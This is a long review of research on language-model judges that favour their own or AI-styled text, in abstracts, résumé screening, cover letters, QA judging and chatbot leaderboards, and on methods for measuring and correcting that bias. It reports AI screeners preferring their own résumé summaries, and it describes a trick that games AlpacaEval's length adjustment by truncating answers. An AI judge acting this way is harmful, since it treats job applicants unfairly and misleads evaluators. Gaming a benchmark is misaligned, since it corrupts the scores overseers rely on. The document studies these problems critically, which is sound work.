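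The readers rated the edited abstracts highest for clarity, conciseness and trustworthiness, and gave the fully AI-written abstracts the lowest ratings. The same model produced both, so if the readers had simply liked the sound of AI prose, they should have rated both highly. A more natural explanation is that the model improved the wording but was worse than the authors at deciding what the abstract should contain.

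This is consistent with Laurito and colleagues' finding that their assistants leaned towards GPT-4's abstracts, because GPT-4 is much stronger than Llama 3.1 8B and those assistants were not choosing between papers in their own field. It also shows that a phrase like "people's preference for AI abstracts" means little until someone specifies the people, the model and how much of the writing the model did.

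Two details of the design complicate the result. Akpinar and colleagues disclosed each abstract's authorship to some readers and asked the others to guess it, and readers' beliefs about authorship affected their ratings. The model also had instructions to write 150 to 200 words in short, direct sentences, while the human authors had written their abstracts years earlier without those instructions. Part of the edited version's advantage may therefore come from the guidelines, which a human editor could also have followed.

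Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, studied only AI editing. They took 3,000 passages from language technology papers published in 2022, mostly from introductions, and prompted GPT-3.5 to improve each one. Their ten prompts came from a survey of colleagues and students and included "Please polish the following text". In a pilot study, 20 experts in the field rated 200 pairs of original and edited passages for clarity, authenticity, trustworthiness and excitement.

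Overall, the experts found the edited passages clearer and more exciting. The paper's summary mentions no similar gain in trustworthiness or authenticity, and the experts' comments about language models were often negative. Readers can apparently find a passage clearer without trusting it more.

Experts said that the edited passages were easier to understand, which is surprising given how the model had changed them. Miletić and Falk found that text edited by a model has longer and more complex words and a less varied vocabulary. In papers published after ChatGPT's release, "utilize" became more common relative to "use", and "subsequently" relative to "then". Style guides have long warned against such word choices.

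The model may have fixed the grammar and connected the sentences better, which would outweigh a few pompous words. Or the passages may have felt clear because they sounded polished and professional. If so, the experts showed the same halo effect that Kulveit and colleagues suspect in language models. Distinguishing these explanations would require testing comprehension, such as by asking readers what a passage claimed, because clarity ratings measure only how clear the text felt.

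### Whose judgement counts as quality?

How biased a model appears can depend on which human readers it is compared with. Suppose a language model judge read the prompted fiction excerpts and chose the AI text for quality in 70% of pairs. That rate would be 43 percentage points higher than the trained readers' rate and 13 points higher than the general readers' rate. With the fine-tuned excerpts, the same 70% would be 12 points higher than the trained readers' rate and equal to the general readers' rate.

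One could argue that trained readers should set the standard because they notice more and agree with one another. General readers could answer that most books are written for them. Both arguments are reasonable, but they apply to different uses. A literary magazine that screens submissions with a model wants to know whether the model shares its editors' taste. A company that sells light fiction cares more about whether its customers will enjoy the book, and it would be odd to call its model biased for agreeing with them.

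If the intended use determines which group of readers sets the standard, a researcher who sees the results first can pick the group that makes a model look biased or fair. Naming the group in advance prevents this. Chakrabarty and colleagues registered their design before the experiment and reported both groups separately, so readers of the paper can see that the groups disagreed. A single pooled figure would have hidden the disagreement.

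Even the right group of readers can't separate style from quality if people and models respond to the same surface features. Given 100 pairs of equally good texts in which the AI-written one is more polished, a reader who ignored the polish would choose the AI text about 50 times. If polish leads people to choose it 57 times and a model judge to choose it 70 times, measuring the judge against people would put its bias at 13 points instead of the true 20, because people share part of that bias.

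The upper limit that Laurito and colleagues took from human choices would be too high in this example. It can also be too low if readers mark a text down because they suspect a model wrote it.

For some kinds of text, researchers can partly avoid the problem by checking the content. Akpinar and colleagues cite work by Peters and Chin-Yee, who found that language models tend to exaggerate and overgeneralise when they summarise scientific papers. A reader who sees only the abstract may well rate an exaggerated claim highly for clarity and trust, but comparing the claim with the paper can show that it is wrong, whatever readers think of the prose.

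## Résumé screening with quality held constant

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested whether language models that screen job applicants favour their own writing, using the summaries at the top of résumés. A reader can check such a summary against the jobs and degrees listed below it. The larger models chose their own summaries over human-written ones almost every time, and still strongly favoured them after a statistical control for quality. The strength of that second finding depends on which aspects of quality the control could measure.

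### How the experiment worked

The human résumés came from LiveCareer.com, a résumé-building site, and were written by job seekers before language models were in wide use. The team started with a public collection of 2,484 résumés and dropped those without a usable summary, which left 2,245 from 24 occupations.

Models replaced only the summary, the short paragraph in which candidates describe themselves. Each model wrote a new summary of 30 to 80 words from the rest of the résumé, without seeing the human summary. Roughly the middle half of the human summaries fell within that range, but their full range was 3 to 1,216 words.

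Nine models both wrote and judged summaries: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4-turbo, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen 2.5 72B, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama. Each judge compared its own summary with a human-written one for the same candidate, shown in random order, and had to pick the stronger candidate on "relevance, skills, and experience". The prompt did not name a job. Xu and colleagues explain in a revised version of the paper that the judge saw only the two summaries, not the rest of the résumé.

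### What the percentages mean

Raw bias is the share of pairs in which the judge chose its own summary, minus the share in which it chose the human-written one. GPT-4o chose its own in 98.8% of pairs and the human-written one in 1.2%, so its raw bias is 97.6%.

The second measure takes quality into account. It comes from research on fair algorithms, where its name is "equal opportunity", and it needs someone to decide which summary in each pair is really better:

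$$\text{bias} = P(\text{judge picks own} \mid \text{own is better}) - P(\text{judge picks human} \mid \text{human is better})$$

A judge that picks the better summary equally often whoever wrote it scores 0, and a judge that always picks its own scores 100%.

The first version of the paper put this adjusted bias at 68% to 88% for the major models. The revised version, which uses a different list of controls, puts it at 67% to 82%. A bias of 82% means that the judge picks its own summary 91% of the time and the human one 9%. The university's announcement, Robert H. Smith School of Business' *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, Smith Study Finds* (2026), calls these figures "self-preference rates", which are easy to misread as how often the judge picks its own summary.

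### The statistical control

Nobody had rated all 2,245 pairs, so Xu and colleagues estimated the adjusted bias with a regression. They first ran each summary through LIWC, a program that counts types of words and scores a text for qualities such as confidence and emotional tone. They then measured how closely each summary matched the rest of the résumé, both in shared word sequences and in meaning. Finally, they fitted a model that predicts the judge's choice from the differences between the two summaries:

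$$\ln\frac{P(\text{own})}{P(\text{human})} = \beta_1 + \beta_2\,\Delta\text{wording} + \beta_3\,\Delta\text{similarity to résumé}$$

If two summaries are equal on every measure, both differences are zero and only β₁ remains. For GPT-4o, β₁ is 2.305, which means odds of about 10 to 1 in favour of its own summary, or a probability of about 91%.

But two summaries can match on all these measures even when an employer would learn more from one of them. In an example from the paper, the human-written summary opens by saying that the candidate wants a customer service job where they can use a "friendly and outgoing attitude". GPT-4o's version mentions a degree from Ohio State University, fluency in Twi, and work as a teacher, nursing aide, receptionist and cook. The judge has to compare skills and experience without seeing the résumé, which would show that the two candidates are the same person,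 so choosing GPT-4o's version seems reasonable. The similarity scores partly capture these extra facts, but they measure overlap with the résumé, not how much a fact such as a degree matters to an employer.

The regression also relies on very few cases to estimate how GPT-4o would choose between evenly matched summaries, because GPT-4o rejected its own summary in only about 27 of 2,245 pairs.

The control can also make the bias look too small, because many of its measures describe style. If a judge favors a confident tone for no good reason, the regression attributes that preference to quality and removes it from the bias. The 82% could therefore be too high or too low.

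### When models could only reword

A second version of the experiment controls for the extra facts more directly. Each model had to make the human summary "clearer and more polished" without adding, removing or exaggerating anything. The table shows both measures of bias, in per cent, for both kinds of summary.

| Judge | New summary, raw | New summary, adjusted | Reworded, raw | Reworded, adjusted |
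|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98 | 82 | 79 | 49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96 | 79 | 93 | 69 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 96 | 78 | 79 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96 | 72 | 91 | 64 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 94 | 68 | 88 | 54 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 93 | 67 | 91 | 63 |
| Mistral 7B | 57 | 28 | 50 | 26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26 | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −3 | −1 | −11 | −6 |

The adjusted bias of GPT-4o and Qwen fell by about two fifths, so the extra facts probably explain a good part of their original preference. GPT-4-turbo's bias barely changed. This is the paper's strongest evidence, because completeness can no longer explain much of the remaining preference.

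The summaries can still differ in clarity. The models were told to write more clearly, and if they succeeded, a judge that picks the reworded summary may be right. Clear writing has value to employers, according to a field experiment with nearly half a million job seekers in *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2025). Software that corrected and simplified their résumés, without generating text, raised their chance of being hired by 8%, and there was no sign that employers were less satisfied with the people they hired.

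Some models also seem not to have followed the rules strictly. Llama 3.3 70B changed a candidate who was "motivated to maintain customer satisfaction" into one dedicated to "delivering exceptional customer satisfaction". A judge could prefer the second version for its stronger claim.

The pattern by size could also reflect differences in how well the models judge quality. Xu and colleagues suggest that larger models are more sensitive to their own style. But the smallest Llama chose its own summaries and the human ones about equally often, and a judge that couldn't tell good summaries from bad would do the same.

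### What the human raters add

To measure quality directly, the team recruited 18 people through Prolific. The comparisons covered three of the models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, and three people rated the same 30 pairs for each comparison. The raters scored both summaries for clarity, fluency, coherence, conciseness and overall quality, then chose the better one without being told who had written either.

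All three judges chose their own summary over the human one every time, even when the raters preferred the human one. In the first version of the paper, Xu and colleagues reported this as a bias of 100% and acknowledged that 30 pairs is a small sample. The revised version still includes the finding but leaves out the 100% figure.

The 100% figure mostly repeats the raw result. A judge that picks its own summary 98.8% of the time has about a 70% chance of picking it in all 30 pairs, whatever the raters prefer. The figure shows models disagreeing with the raters only in pairs where the raters preferred the human summary. The paper doesn't report how many of the 30 pairs those were, so the finding could rest on 15 pairs or on only two.

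The raters also had a different task from the judges. They had to say which summary represented the original résumé more effectively, and they could open that résumé, while the judges had to name the stronger candidate without seeing the résumé. If the résumé still contained its original summary, as the paper's sample résumé does, any rater who opened it could see which summary was the human one.

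### A model's own text against other models' text

Xu and colleagues also tested whether models prefer their own writing specifically or AI writing in general. They had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B compare their own new summaries with one another's. The models' preference for their own summaries was much weaker and less consistent in these comparisons.

After the statistical control, DeepSeek's bias towards its own text was 12% against GPT-4o and 15.5% against Llama. GPT-4o's bias was 5% against Llama, which was not statistically significant, and −18% against DeepSeek, meaning it preferred DeepSeek's summaries. Llama had no significant preference either way.

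Even DeepSeek's result is less clear than it looks. The test that Panickssery and colleagues used on news summaries works here too: two judges' rates of choosing their own text point to self-preference only if they add up to more than 100%. The raw choices give these rates:

| Pair of judges | First chooses own | Second chooses own | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o | 64% | 30% | 94% |
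| DeepSeek and Llama | 84% | 47% | 131% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | 73% | 51% | 123% |

DeepSeek chose its own summaries over GPT-4o's 64% of the time, and GPT-4o chose DeepSeek's 70% of the time. Both models therefore favored DeepSeek's summaries, which may be better or may just be the kind models prefer. In the other two pairings, the rates at which the models chose their own summaries add up to more than 100%, which fits self-preference, although Llama's rates near 50% suggest that it may just have had little preference either way.

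With reworded summaries, all three judges, including GPT-4o, usually rejected GPT-4o's text. GPT-4o chose its own only about a quarter of the time. In the paper's example, GPT-4o changed the original less than DeepSeek and Llama did, so the judges may have favored heavier editing.

The human ratings are inconclusive. In the first version of their paper, Xu and colleagues reported a significant bias of 12.92% for Llama against GPT-4o, with a 95% interval from 12.44 to 13.39. Thirty pairs can't give such a precise estimate. In the revised version, the interval runs from −22 to 47, and none of the comparisons between models is significant by human ratings.

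A larger and newer study also finds little self-preference. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write cover letters for the same 500 pairings of candidate and job. Nine of those models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then scored the letters from 1 to 10. When the judges also saw the CV, DeepSeek V4 Flash showed the strongest self-preference, scoring its own letters 0.22 points above the average score it gave. But the nine judges together also scored those letters 0.10 points above average, so only a little over 0.1 points is specific to DeepSeek as a judge.

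Measurable features of the text, such as readability and closeness to the job advertisement, explained almost exactly as much of the remaining variation in scores as the writer's identity did. Pagan and colleagues conclude that little of the effect is a reaction to who wrote the text. They call the preference a bias because each comparison is between letters for the same candidate, but the letters differ, and one that matches the job advertisement more closely may be better.

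### The simulated shortlist

To estimate the effect on job seekers, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlisting in all 24 occupations, with 30 runs for each. In every run they entered five candidates twice, once with the human summary and once with a new summary by the screening model. The screening model (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 or Llama 3.3 70B) then chose four of the ten entries. A model with no preference would choose two of each kind on average.

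The AI summaries did better in every occupation. The team describes candidates who use the screener's model as 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist, with the largest advantage in sales and accounting and the smallest in agriculture and automobile jobs. This wording may understate the result, because the chart behind these numbers plots the AI percentage minus the human percentage. If those are shares of the shortlist, a gap of 60 points means 80% against 20%, so an AI summary was four times as likely to get a place. A gap of 23 points means it was about 1.6 times as likely.

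Several assumptions have the opposite effect. Half of the entries used the same model as the employer. The summaries were newly written, so they could include facts from the rest of the résumé, and the screener again read only the summaries. Its prompt asked for the best fit for "the role" without naming one, and no recruiter looked at the results.

Hiding the rest of the application probably has a large effect on the results. In the cover-letter study, the best-liked model's advantage fell from 0.45 points to 0.12 when the judges could also read the CV. Pagan and colleagues also estimated that, in the worst pairing of models, 1.8 more of 25 stronger candidates would lose their places when weaker candidates used a better-liked model than when everyone used the same one. These comparisons include no human-written letters, so they can't replace the shortlist figures, but they suggest that a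 realistic screening process would show a smaller effect.

### Two ways to reduce the preference

Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they told the judge to focus only on the quality of the content and not to consider or infer whether a human or an AI wrote the résumés. In the second, they took a majority vote among the original judge and the two smallest Llama models. The table gives the adjusted bias against human summaries.

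| Judge | Before | With the instruction | With majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

The team chose both remedies to disrupt self-recognition, on the theory that models favour text they recognise as their own. The results are weak evidence for that theory because the experiment didn't measure whether the judges recognised their own text.

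The majority vote would reduce the bias whatever its cause. If the two small models voted at random, they would disagree half the time, leaving the original judge to decide. The other half of the time they would agree, favouring each summary equally often. This would halve the bias, from 82% to 41% for GPT-4o. The bias would fall further if the small models agreed more than half the time, which is likely for two models of the same family. Random votes would reduce a sound preference for the better summary by the same proportion.

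The instruction is more informative, because it changed the verdicts while the summaries stayed the same. At least part of the preference therefore depends on how the judge approaches the task. But the instruction combines two requests, to ignore the source and to focus on content, and the team didn't test them separately. The first request also covers human and AI authorship in general, so the result is consistent with a general preference for AI text as well as with self-preference. A lower bias also doesn't prove better judgement, since a judge told to disregard AI authorship might overcorrect and pick weaker human summaries. A test would need pairs in which one summary is known to be better, to see whether the instruction makes judges choose it more often.

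## Rewriting and statistical adjustment to remove style

In the résumé experiment, telling a judge to ignore authorship lowered its preference but left the style of the summaries unchanged. A more direct test is to remove the style and check whether the preference disappears too. Researchers can rewrite the texts to remove the style, or they can estimate how much style contributed to the results and subtract it. Both methods require knowing what the style consists of.

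### What sets AI-written text apart

*Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (Massaro, 2026) compared two collections of about eight million words each. The human collection contained 122,758 different words and the AI collection 46,260. The AI texts also repeated phrases more. "One of the most" occurred 2,787 times in them and 870 times in the human texts. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini use "tapestry", "palpable" and "camaraderie" more than 100 times as often as people do, according to work by Reinhart and colleagues summarised in *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026).

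A single AI text can still have a varied vocabulary. In the largest group of creative texts in *Human vs. LLM Creativity*, the AI texts scored 190.8 on a measure of word variety and the human texts 97.2. The repetition is mainly between texts. *emb-diversity* (2026) measured how far apart essays on the same topics were, using one program that represents meaning and another that represents style. The AI essays were about as far apart in meaning as the human ones (0.824 against 0.825), but much closer together in style (an average distance of 0.089 against 0.348).

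Sentence structure differs as well. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) reports a finding by Reinhart and colleagues that chat models use present participial clauses, such as "killing all on board", two to five times as often as people do. The models also use more nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "commitment"). *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found both patterns in almost every model and type of text it covered. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays people wrote with a model had half as many pronouns as essays they wrote alone, and a third more adjectives.

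Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave 16 models the first 500 words of British texts and had them continue in the same style. In English, narrativity, the degree to which a text tells a story with past events and third-person characters, hardly changed on average. The models shifted much more towards explicit reference, spelling out what a sentence refers to instead of relying on words like "here" and "then". Base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, often stayed closer to the human style, so some of these differences probably come from instruction training.

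Layout and length vary a lot from model to model. On the same 805 instructions, GPT-4 Turbo's answers averaged 2,049 characters and Claude 2's averaged 1,069. Miletić and Falk found that, in scientific prose, the human versions had more brackets and the edited versions had more commas.

Some of these differences involve content too. In *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026) had models write opening paragraphs for New York Times articles from only a headline and three words. Newer models used a narrower range of grammatical constructions than both journalists and older models, apparently because they avoided names, dates and measurements. With so little to go on, leaving out facts kept the models from inventing them, but a news story without names is worse whatever its style. A rewrite would have to add information to make such a paragraph read like the journalist's.

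### Swapping two words

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) began with a very small change. They used 2,086 multiple-choice questions about long stories and magazine articles. Five models each picked an option and gave a short reason, then judged their own answers against those of the other models. Mahbub and Feng showed each pair in both orders and dropped verdicts that changed with the order. They kept only pairs with exactly one correct answer, so every verdict was either right or wrong.

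Self-preference is harmful when a judge chooses its own answer even though it is the wrong one. The three larger models were the most prone to this. DeepSeek-V3 was one of the most accurate judges overall, but it gave its own answers a win rate of 73%, when the true rate was 66%.

Another model then replaced two words in each judge's answer with synonyms, and the judges chose their own wrong answers less often. The team repeated the test with four more judges, whose share of correct verdicts in these cases rose by three to seven percentage points. Mistral Small 24B's share rose from 26.8% to 33.5%.

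A bad synonym could have made the answer worse, so the team ran two checks. In 2,500 blind comparisons, human raters found no difference in quality between the original and altered answers. The synonym swap also affected judges much more when the altered answer was their own than when both answers came from other models. The second check is especially useful because a clumsy word should count against an answer whichever model judges it.

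The swap also made judges less likely to choose their own answers when those were right. Across these cases and those where their own answers were wrong, six of nine judges became more accurate, but DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell by 2.8 points.

Mahbub and Feng think the swap works by making it harder for judges to recognise their own writing. Recognition and harmful self-preference were correlated in their data (0.63). But Mistral, which gained the most from the swap of the four additional judges, identified its own answers only 8% of the time and still chose them in 73% of the cases where they were wrong. Familiar wording, which can be measured by perplexity, may attract a judge even when it doesn't recognise the text as its own.

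Restyling also helped with computer code, where tests can confirm that the new version produces the same output. When Llama 3.3 70B compared its own faulty programs with correct ones by GPT-3.5 Turbo, it chose the correct program 22.7% of the time before its own was restyled and 54.5% afterwards. These percentages are consistent with 5 and 12 correct choices out of 22, so the size of the gain is very uncertain.

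### Putting both answers in the judge's words

Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the difference in style altogether by having each judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own words. The judges chose their own wrong answers more often than they had with the original texts. If style caused the preference, the preference should have shrunk further.

The team argues that once both answers sound alike, the judge picks the one it agrees with. This explains why some preference would remain, but it explains less well why the preference would grow. A model may also paraphrase an argument poorly when it disagrees with it, which would make the correct answer less convincing. The human raters compared originals with synonym swaps, so they didn't assess the paraphrases.

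In a further test, Mahbub and Feng showed the judge its own answer with the rival's reason, and the rival's answer with a reason the judge had written. The three stronger models became more willing to choose the rival's answer when it was correct. The researchers take this as a sign that these models favour their own writing even when it argues against their original answer. But a strong model may just write a better argument for the correct answer than its rival did.

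A judge that still prefers its own answer after rewriting may be repeating a mistake rather than favouring its own work. Suppose it misreads a story and answers B. It will later choose B over the correct answer, however the two options are worded, and it would do so even if someone else had written B. A judge that favoured its own answers would also choose B, so paraphrasing can't distinguish the two cases. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) later re-analysed these data to address this kind of problem.

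### Comparing the judge with "gold" judges

Most texts have no answer key. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used other models as the quality standard. Three models that took no part in the comparison (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) decided by majority which of two answers was better. The team calls these the gold judgments. Its measure of self-preference, the DBG score, is the rate at which a judge picks its own answers minus the rate at which the gold judges pick them:

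$$\text{DBG} = \mathbb{E}[\sigma(\delta + b)] - \mathbb{E}[\sigma(\delta)]$$

Here δ is how much better the judge's own answer is, b is the judge's bias towards it, σ is a function that turns a difference in score into a probability, and 𝔼 is the average over all questions. If b is zero, the two terms are equal and the score is zero.

The subtraction can change the conclusion. Qwen 2.5 72B picked its own answers over Llama 3.1 70B's in 52.3% of pairs, while Llama picked Qwen's in 50.0%. The gold judges picked Qwen's answers in 54.5%, more often than Qwen itself did, so Qwen no longer looks slightly biased toward its own answers.

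The gold judges are also language models, so any taste they share counts as quality. Chen and colleagues compared them with human annotators on 100 pairs and found 74% agreement. Chance would produce about 54% agreement, given how often the judges and the annotators chose each model, so the result is roughly 0.43 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Errors by the gold judges matter less if one adds up the scores of the two models in a pair. Let a and b be the rates at which models A and B pick their own answers, and g the rate at which the gold judges pick A's. The sum is

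$$(a - g) + (b - (1 - g)) = a + b - 1$$

and g drops out. What remains is the test that Panickssery and colleagues used on news summaries, which needs no quality standard. The paper's own numbers illustrate this. With three gold judges, the base versions of Llama 3.1 70B and 8B scored 0.4% and 21.6%. When the team left out DeepSeek-V3, they scored 3.3% and 18.7%. The bias seems to move from one model to the other, but the sum is 22.0% both times.

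The team left DeepSeek-V3 out because they used it in the next experiment to rewrite both models' answers in the same "attractive" or "humorous" style. In another experiment, they trained two base models on the same 200,000 conversations. The table shows the DBG scores as percentages.

| Models | Change | Before | After | Sum before | Sum after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B and 8B (base) | Both rewritten as attractive | 3.3 and 18.7 | 1.4 and 7.2 | 22.0 | 8.6 |
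| Qwen 2.5 72B and 7B (chat) | Both rewritten as humorous | 2.0 and 8.4 | 1.2 and 5.9 | 10.4 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B (base) | Same training conversations | 10.5 and 2.1 | 2.1 and 1.1 | 12.6 | 3.2 |

Giving both answers the same style reduced the disagreement between the judges by a lot in the first pair and by about a third in the second. Shared training also had a large effect. The developers' own chat versions of the same two models, which were trained on different data, scored 6.1% and 7.6%. Training models the same way may make them write more alike, but it may also give them shared standards, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

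More seriously, the DBG score counts poor judgement as bias. A judge that chooses at random picks its own answers half the time. If the gold judges pick those answers in only 8% of pairs, the random judge scores 42%. The smallest Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, scored 41.7% against Llama 3.1 70B, and the 14-billion-parameter version scored 2.1%. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased, but Xu and colleagues found that larger models favoured their own résumé summaries more. The two measures treat weak judges in opposite ways, since a random judge would score zero on the one Xu and colleagues used.

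This weakness also affects the rewriting result. DeepSeek-V3 may have corrected errors in the weaker model's answers while changing their style. If the corrections raised those answers' share of the gold judges' picks from 30% to 42%, a judge choosing at random would score 8% instead of 20%, with no change in its bias. The team plotted numerical representations of the texts to check that the rewritten answers kept their meaning. The two versions largely overlapped, but such a plot would be unlikely to reveal a small correction, such as a changed date.

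### Adjusting for length

Statistical adjustment leaves the texts alone. The best-known case is AlpacaEval, a test in which a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. Models could raise their scores just by writing more, so Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts:

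$$\ln\frac{P(\text{model wins})}{P(\text{baseline wins})} = \theta + \phi\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta\text{length}}{s}\right) + \text{instruction term}$$

θ is the model's advantage over the baseline, and φ measures how much the judge rewards that model's extra length. Dividing by s, the typical spread of the length differences, puts them on a common scale, and the function tanh flattens out so that each further paragraph counts for less. The last term allows for the fact that some instructions suit the baseline better than others. To get the adjusted win rate, the team sets the length difference to zero and recalculates the probability.

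The team compared GPT-4 Turbo with itself. With its usual prompt, it wins 50% of the time by definition. It won 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible and 22.9% when told to be concise. The regression adjusted the detailed version's win rate to 51.6%. If all test instructions were alike, this would be a drop from 0.588 to 0.064 on the log-odds scale used in the formula. The regression therefore attributed 0.524, nearly the whole advantage, to length.

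The concise version still lost after adjustment, with a rate of 41.9%. The adjustment may have been too weak, or the shorter answers may have left out something useful and were actually worse.

The adjusted rankings matched human votes better. Their rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. However, any fixed formula can be gamed. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact those that had done well at about the baseline's length. The regression then attributed the failures to shortness, and the win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. A safeguard lowered it to 12.2%, still more than three times the original 3.7%.

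Adjustment also requires the texts being compared to overlap in style. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that if a model's answers are always longer than the baseline's, there are no data on how it would do at equal length, and the regression has to extrapolate. Comparisons of human and AI text often have this problem. For example, in the fiction experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, hardly any prompted AI excerpts had detection scores like those of the human excerpts, so adjusting for the score would leave almost nothing to compare.

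### When style carries quality

*Does style matter?* (LMSYS, 2024) applied a similar method to human votes on Chatbot Arena. It added length, headers, bold text and lists as features in the regression behind the Arena's ranking. For each feature, the regression uses the difference between the two answers divided by their total. A 20-token difference in length therefore counts as a third between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 2% between answers of 500 and 520.

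Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. When the team left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because long answers tend to contain more lists and the coefficient then included part of the effect of length.

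The same thing can happen with quality. Suppose one chatbot always shows its working and another gives only the result. People prefer the first because they can check its reasoning, but its answers are also longer. If the regression has no variable for showing working, the length coefficient absorbs part of its value, and the adjusted ranking gives the more helpful chatbot too little credit. LMSYS mentions this case and says its analysis can't rule out such hidden causes. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) later added controls for emojis and emotional tone to the ranking in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, and similarly warned that a positive tone may go along with better answers.

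Someone has to decide which features count as irrelevant before running the regression, and more data won't settle that choice. Dubois and colleagues treat length as a step between the model and the verdict, and remove any effect that passes through it. This is right if the reader would want two answers of equal length, but wrong if the extra length contains what the reader needed. Similarly, adjusting for clarity in a comparison of edited abstracts would remove the improvement the editing was supposed to make.

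A statistical adjustment can also miss style features. A regression that controls for length and three kinds of markdown does not control for participial clauses or words like "tapestry". A preference that remains after adjustment could come from quality, from authorship, or from one of the many style markers left out of the regression.

### Correcting the judge with human labels

A newer method avoids having to list the irrelevant features. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, presents a software package called evalstats, which uses a technique known as prediction-powered inference. The judge scores every text, people score a random sample of the same texts, and the program uses the differences to correct the judge's overall result. In its simplest form,

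$$\text{corrected result} = \text{judge's average on all texts} + \text{average of (human} - \text{judge) on the sample}$$

The program also gives the judge's scores less weight when they predict the human scores poorly, and it includes the uncertainty from the small sample in the final margin of error.

A judge that agrees well with people can still need the correction. Arawjo tested this on 860 student essays about four topics. A panel of six models had an agreement of 0.66 with trained human raters, which researchers usually call substantial. Yet the panel's raw scores differed between topics by an amount that chance would produce only about twice in 10,000 tries. The human scores for all 860 essays showed no significant difference between topics, and neither did the panel's scores after correction with 30 human labels per topic.

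Another example, which uses data that Arawjo constructed, concerns plain writing directly. A student builds an app that gives feedback on practice job interviews, but the feedback is too long and too much like typical AI prose for the student's liking. The student adds two dozen rules for plain writing, and a judge scores the old and new feedback for 60 interviews on a scale up to 25. The new version scores 0.08 points lower, which is effectively a tie.

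The judge in this example gives longer feedback higher scores, and the plain version is shorter. Arawjo built the data so that the plain version was actually 1.5 points better, but the length bias hid most of the gain. The student then scores both versions of the feedback from 15 interviews by hand. Agreement with the judge looks excellent, at 0.83, because both can generally tell good feedback from bad. But the corrected result, which doesn't require the student to suspect a length bias, puts the plain version 1.43 points ahead, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

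The correction doesn't always lead to the right conclusion. Over 60 random versions of the data, it recovered an average gain of 1.46 points but changed the conclusion in only about 63% of them. It also depends entirely on the human scores. Those scores are reliable by design in the constructed data, but a real student would be grading a feature they had built and hoped would work. Hiding which version is which would help little, because anyone who wrote the rules for plain writing could recognise text that follows them.

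## Perplexity in chatbot comparisons

Human labels can correct a judge's scores without explaining why the scores were wrong. One proposed explanation, the familiarity hypothesis, is that judges favour text they can easily predict, and their own text is especially easy for them to predict. If so, a judge should favour another model's text just as much as its own when the two are equally predictable.

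*Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) compared model scores with human scores and found that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B overrated high-probability sentences. In its example, a judge rating how fully a sentence covers some data gives 3 out of 5 to a correct but unusually worded sentence and 5 to a more predictable one. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) found a similar preference for low-perplexity summaries and called it "familiarity bias".

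### GPT-4 against human voters

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) ran the main test of the hypothesis in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, which first appeared in 2024. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, each with answers from two chatbots and a human vote. Eight of the chatbots also served as judges. The researchers took the probabilities each judge gave to "A" and "B" and averaged them over both orders of the answers.

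They first measured self-preference with the equal-opportunity formula that Xu and colleagues later applied to résumés, using human votes to determine which answer was better. The score is how often the judge picks its own answer when humans preferred it, minus how often it picks a rival's answer when humans preferred that one.

Voters preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed with them in 1,852, or 94.5%. They preferred the rival's answer in 278 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed in 118, or about 42.5%. The difference between these rates, 0.520, was the largest bias among the eight judges. Vicuna 13B and Koala 13B, two open chatbots from 2023, also favoured their own answers, while three other judges had negative scores.

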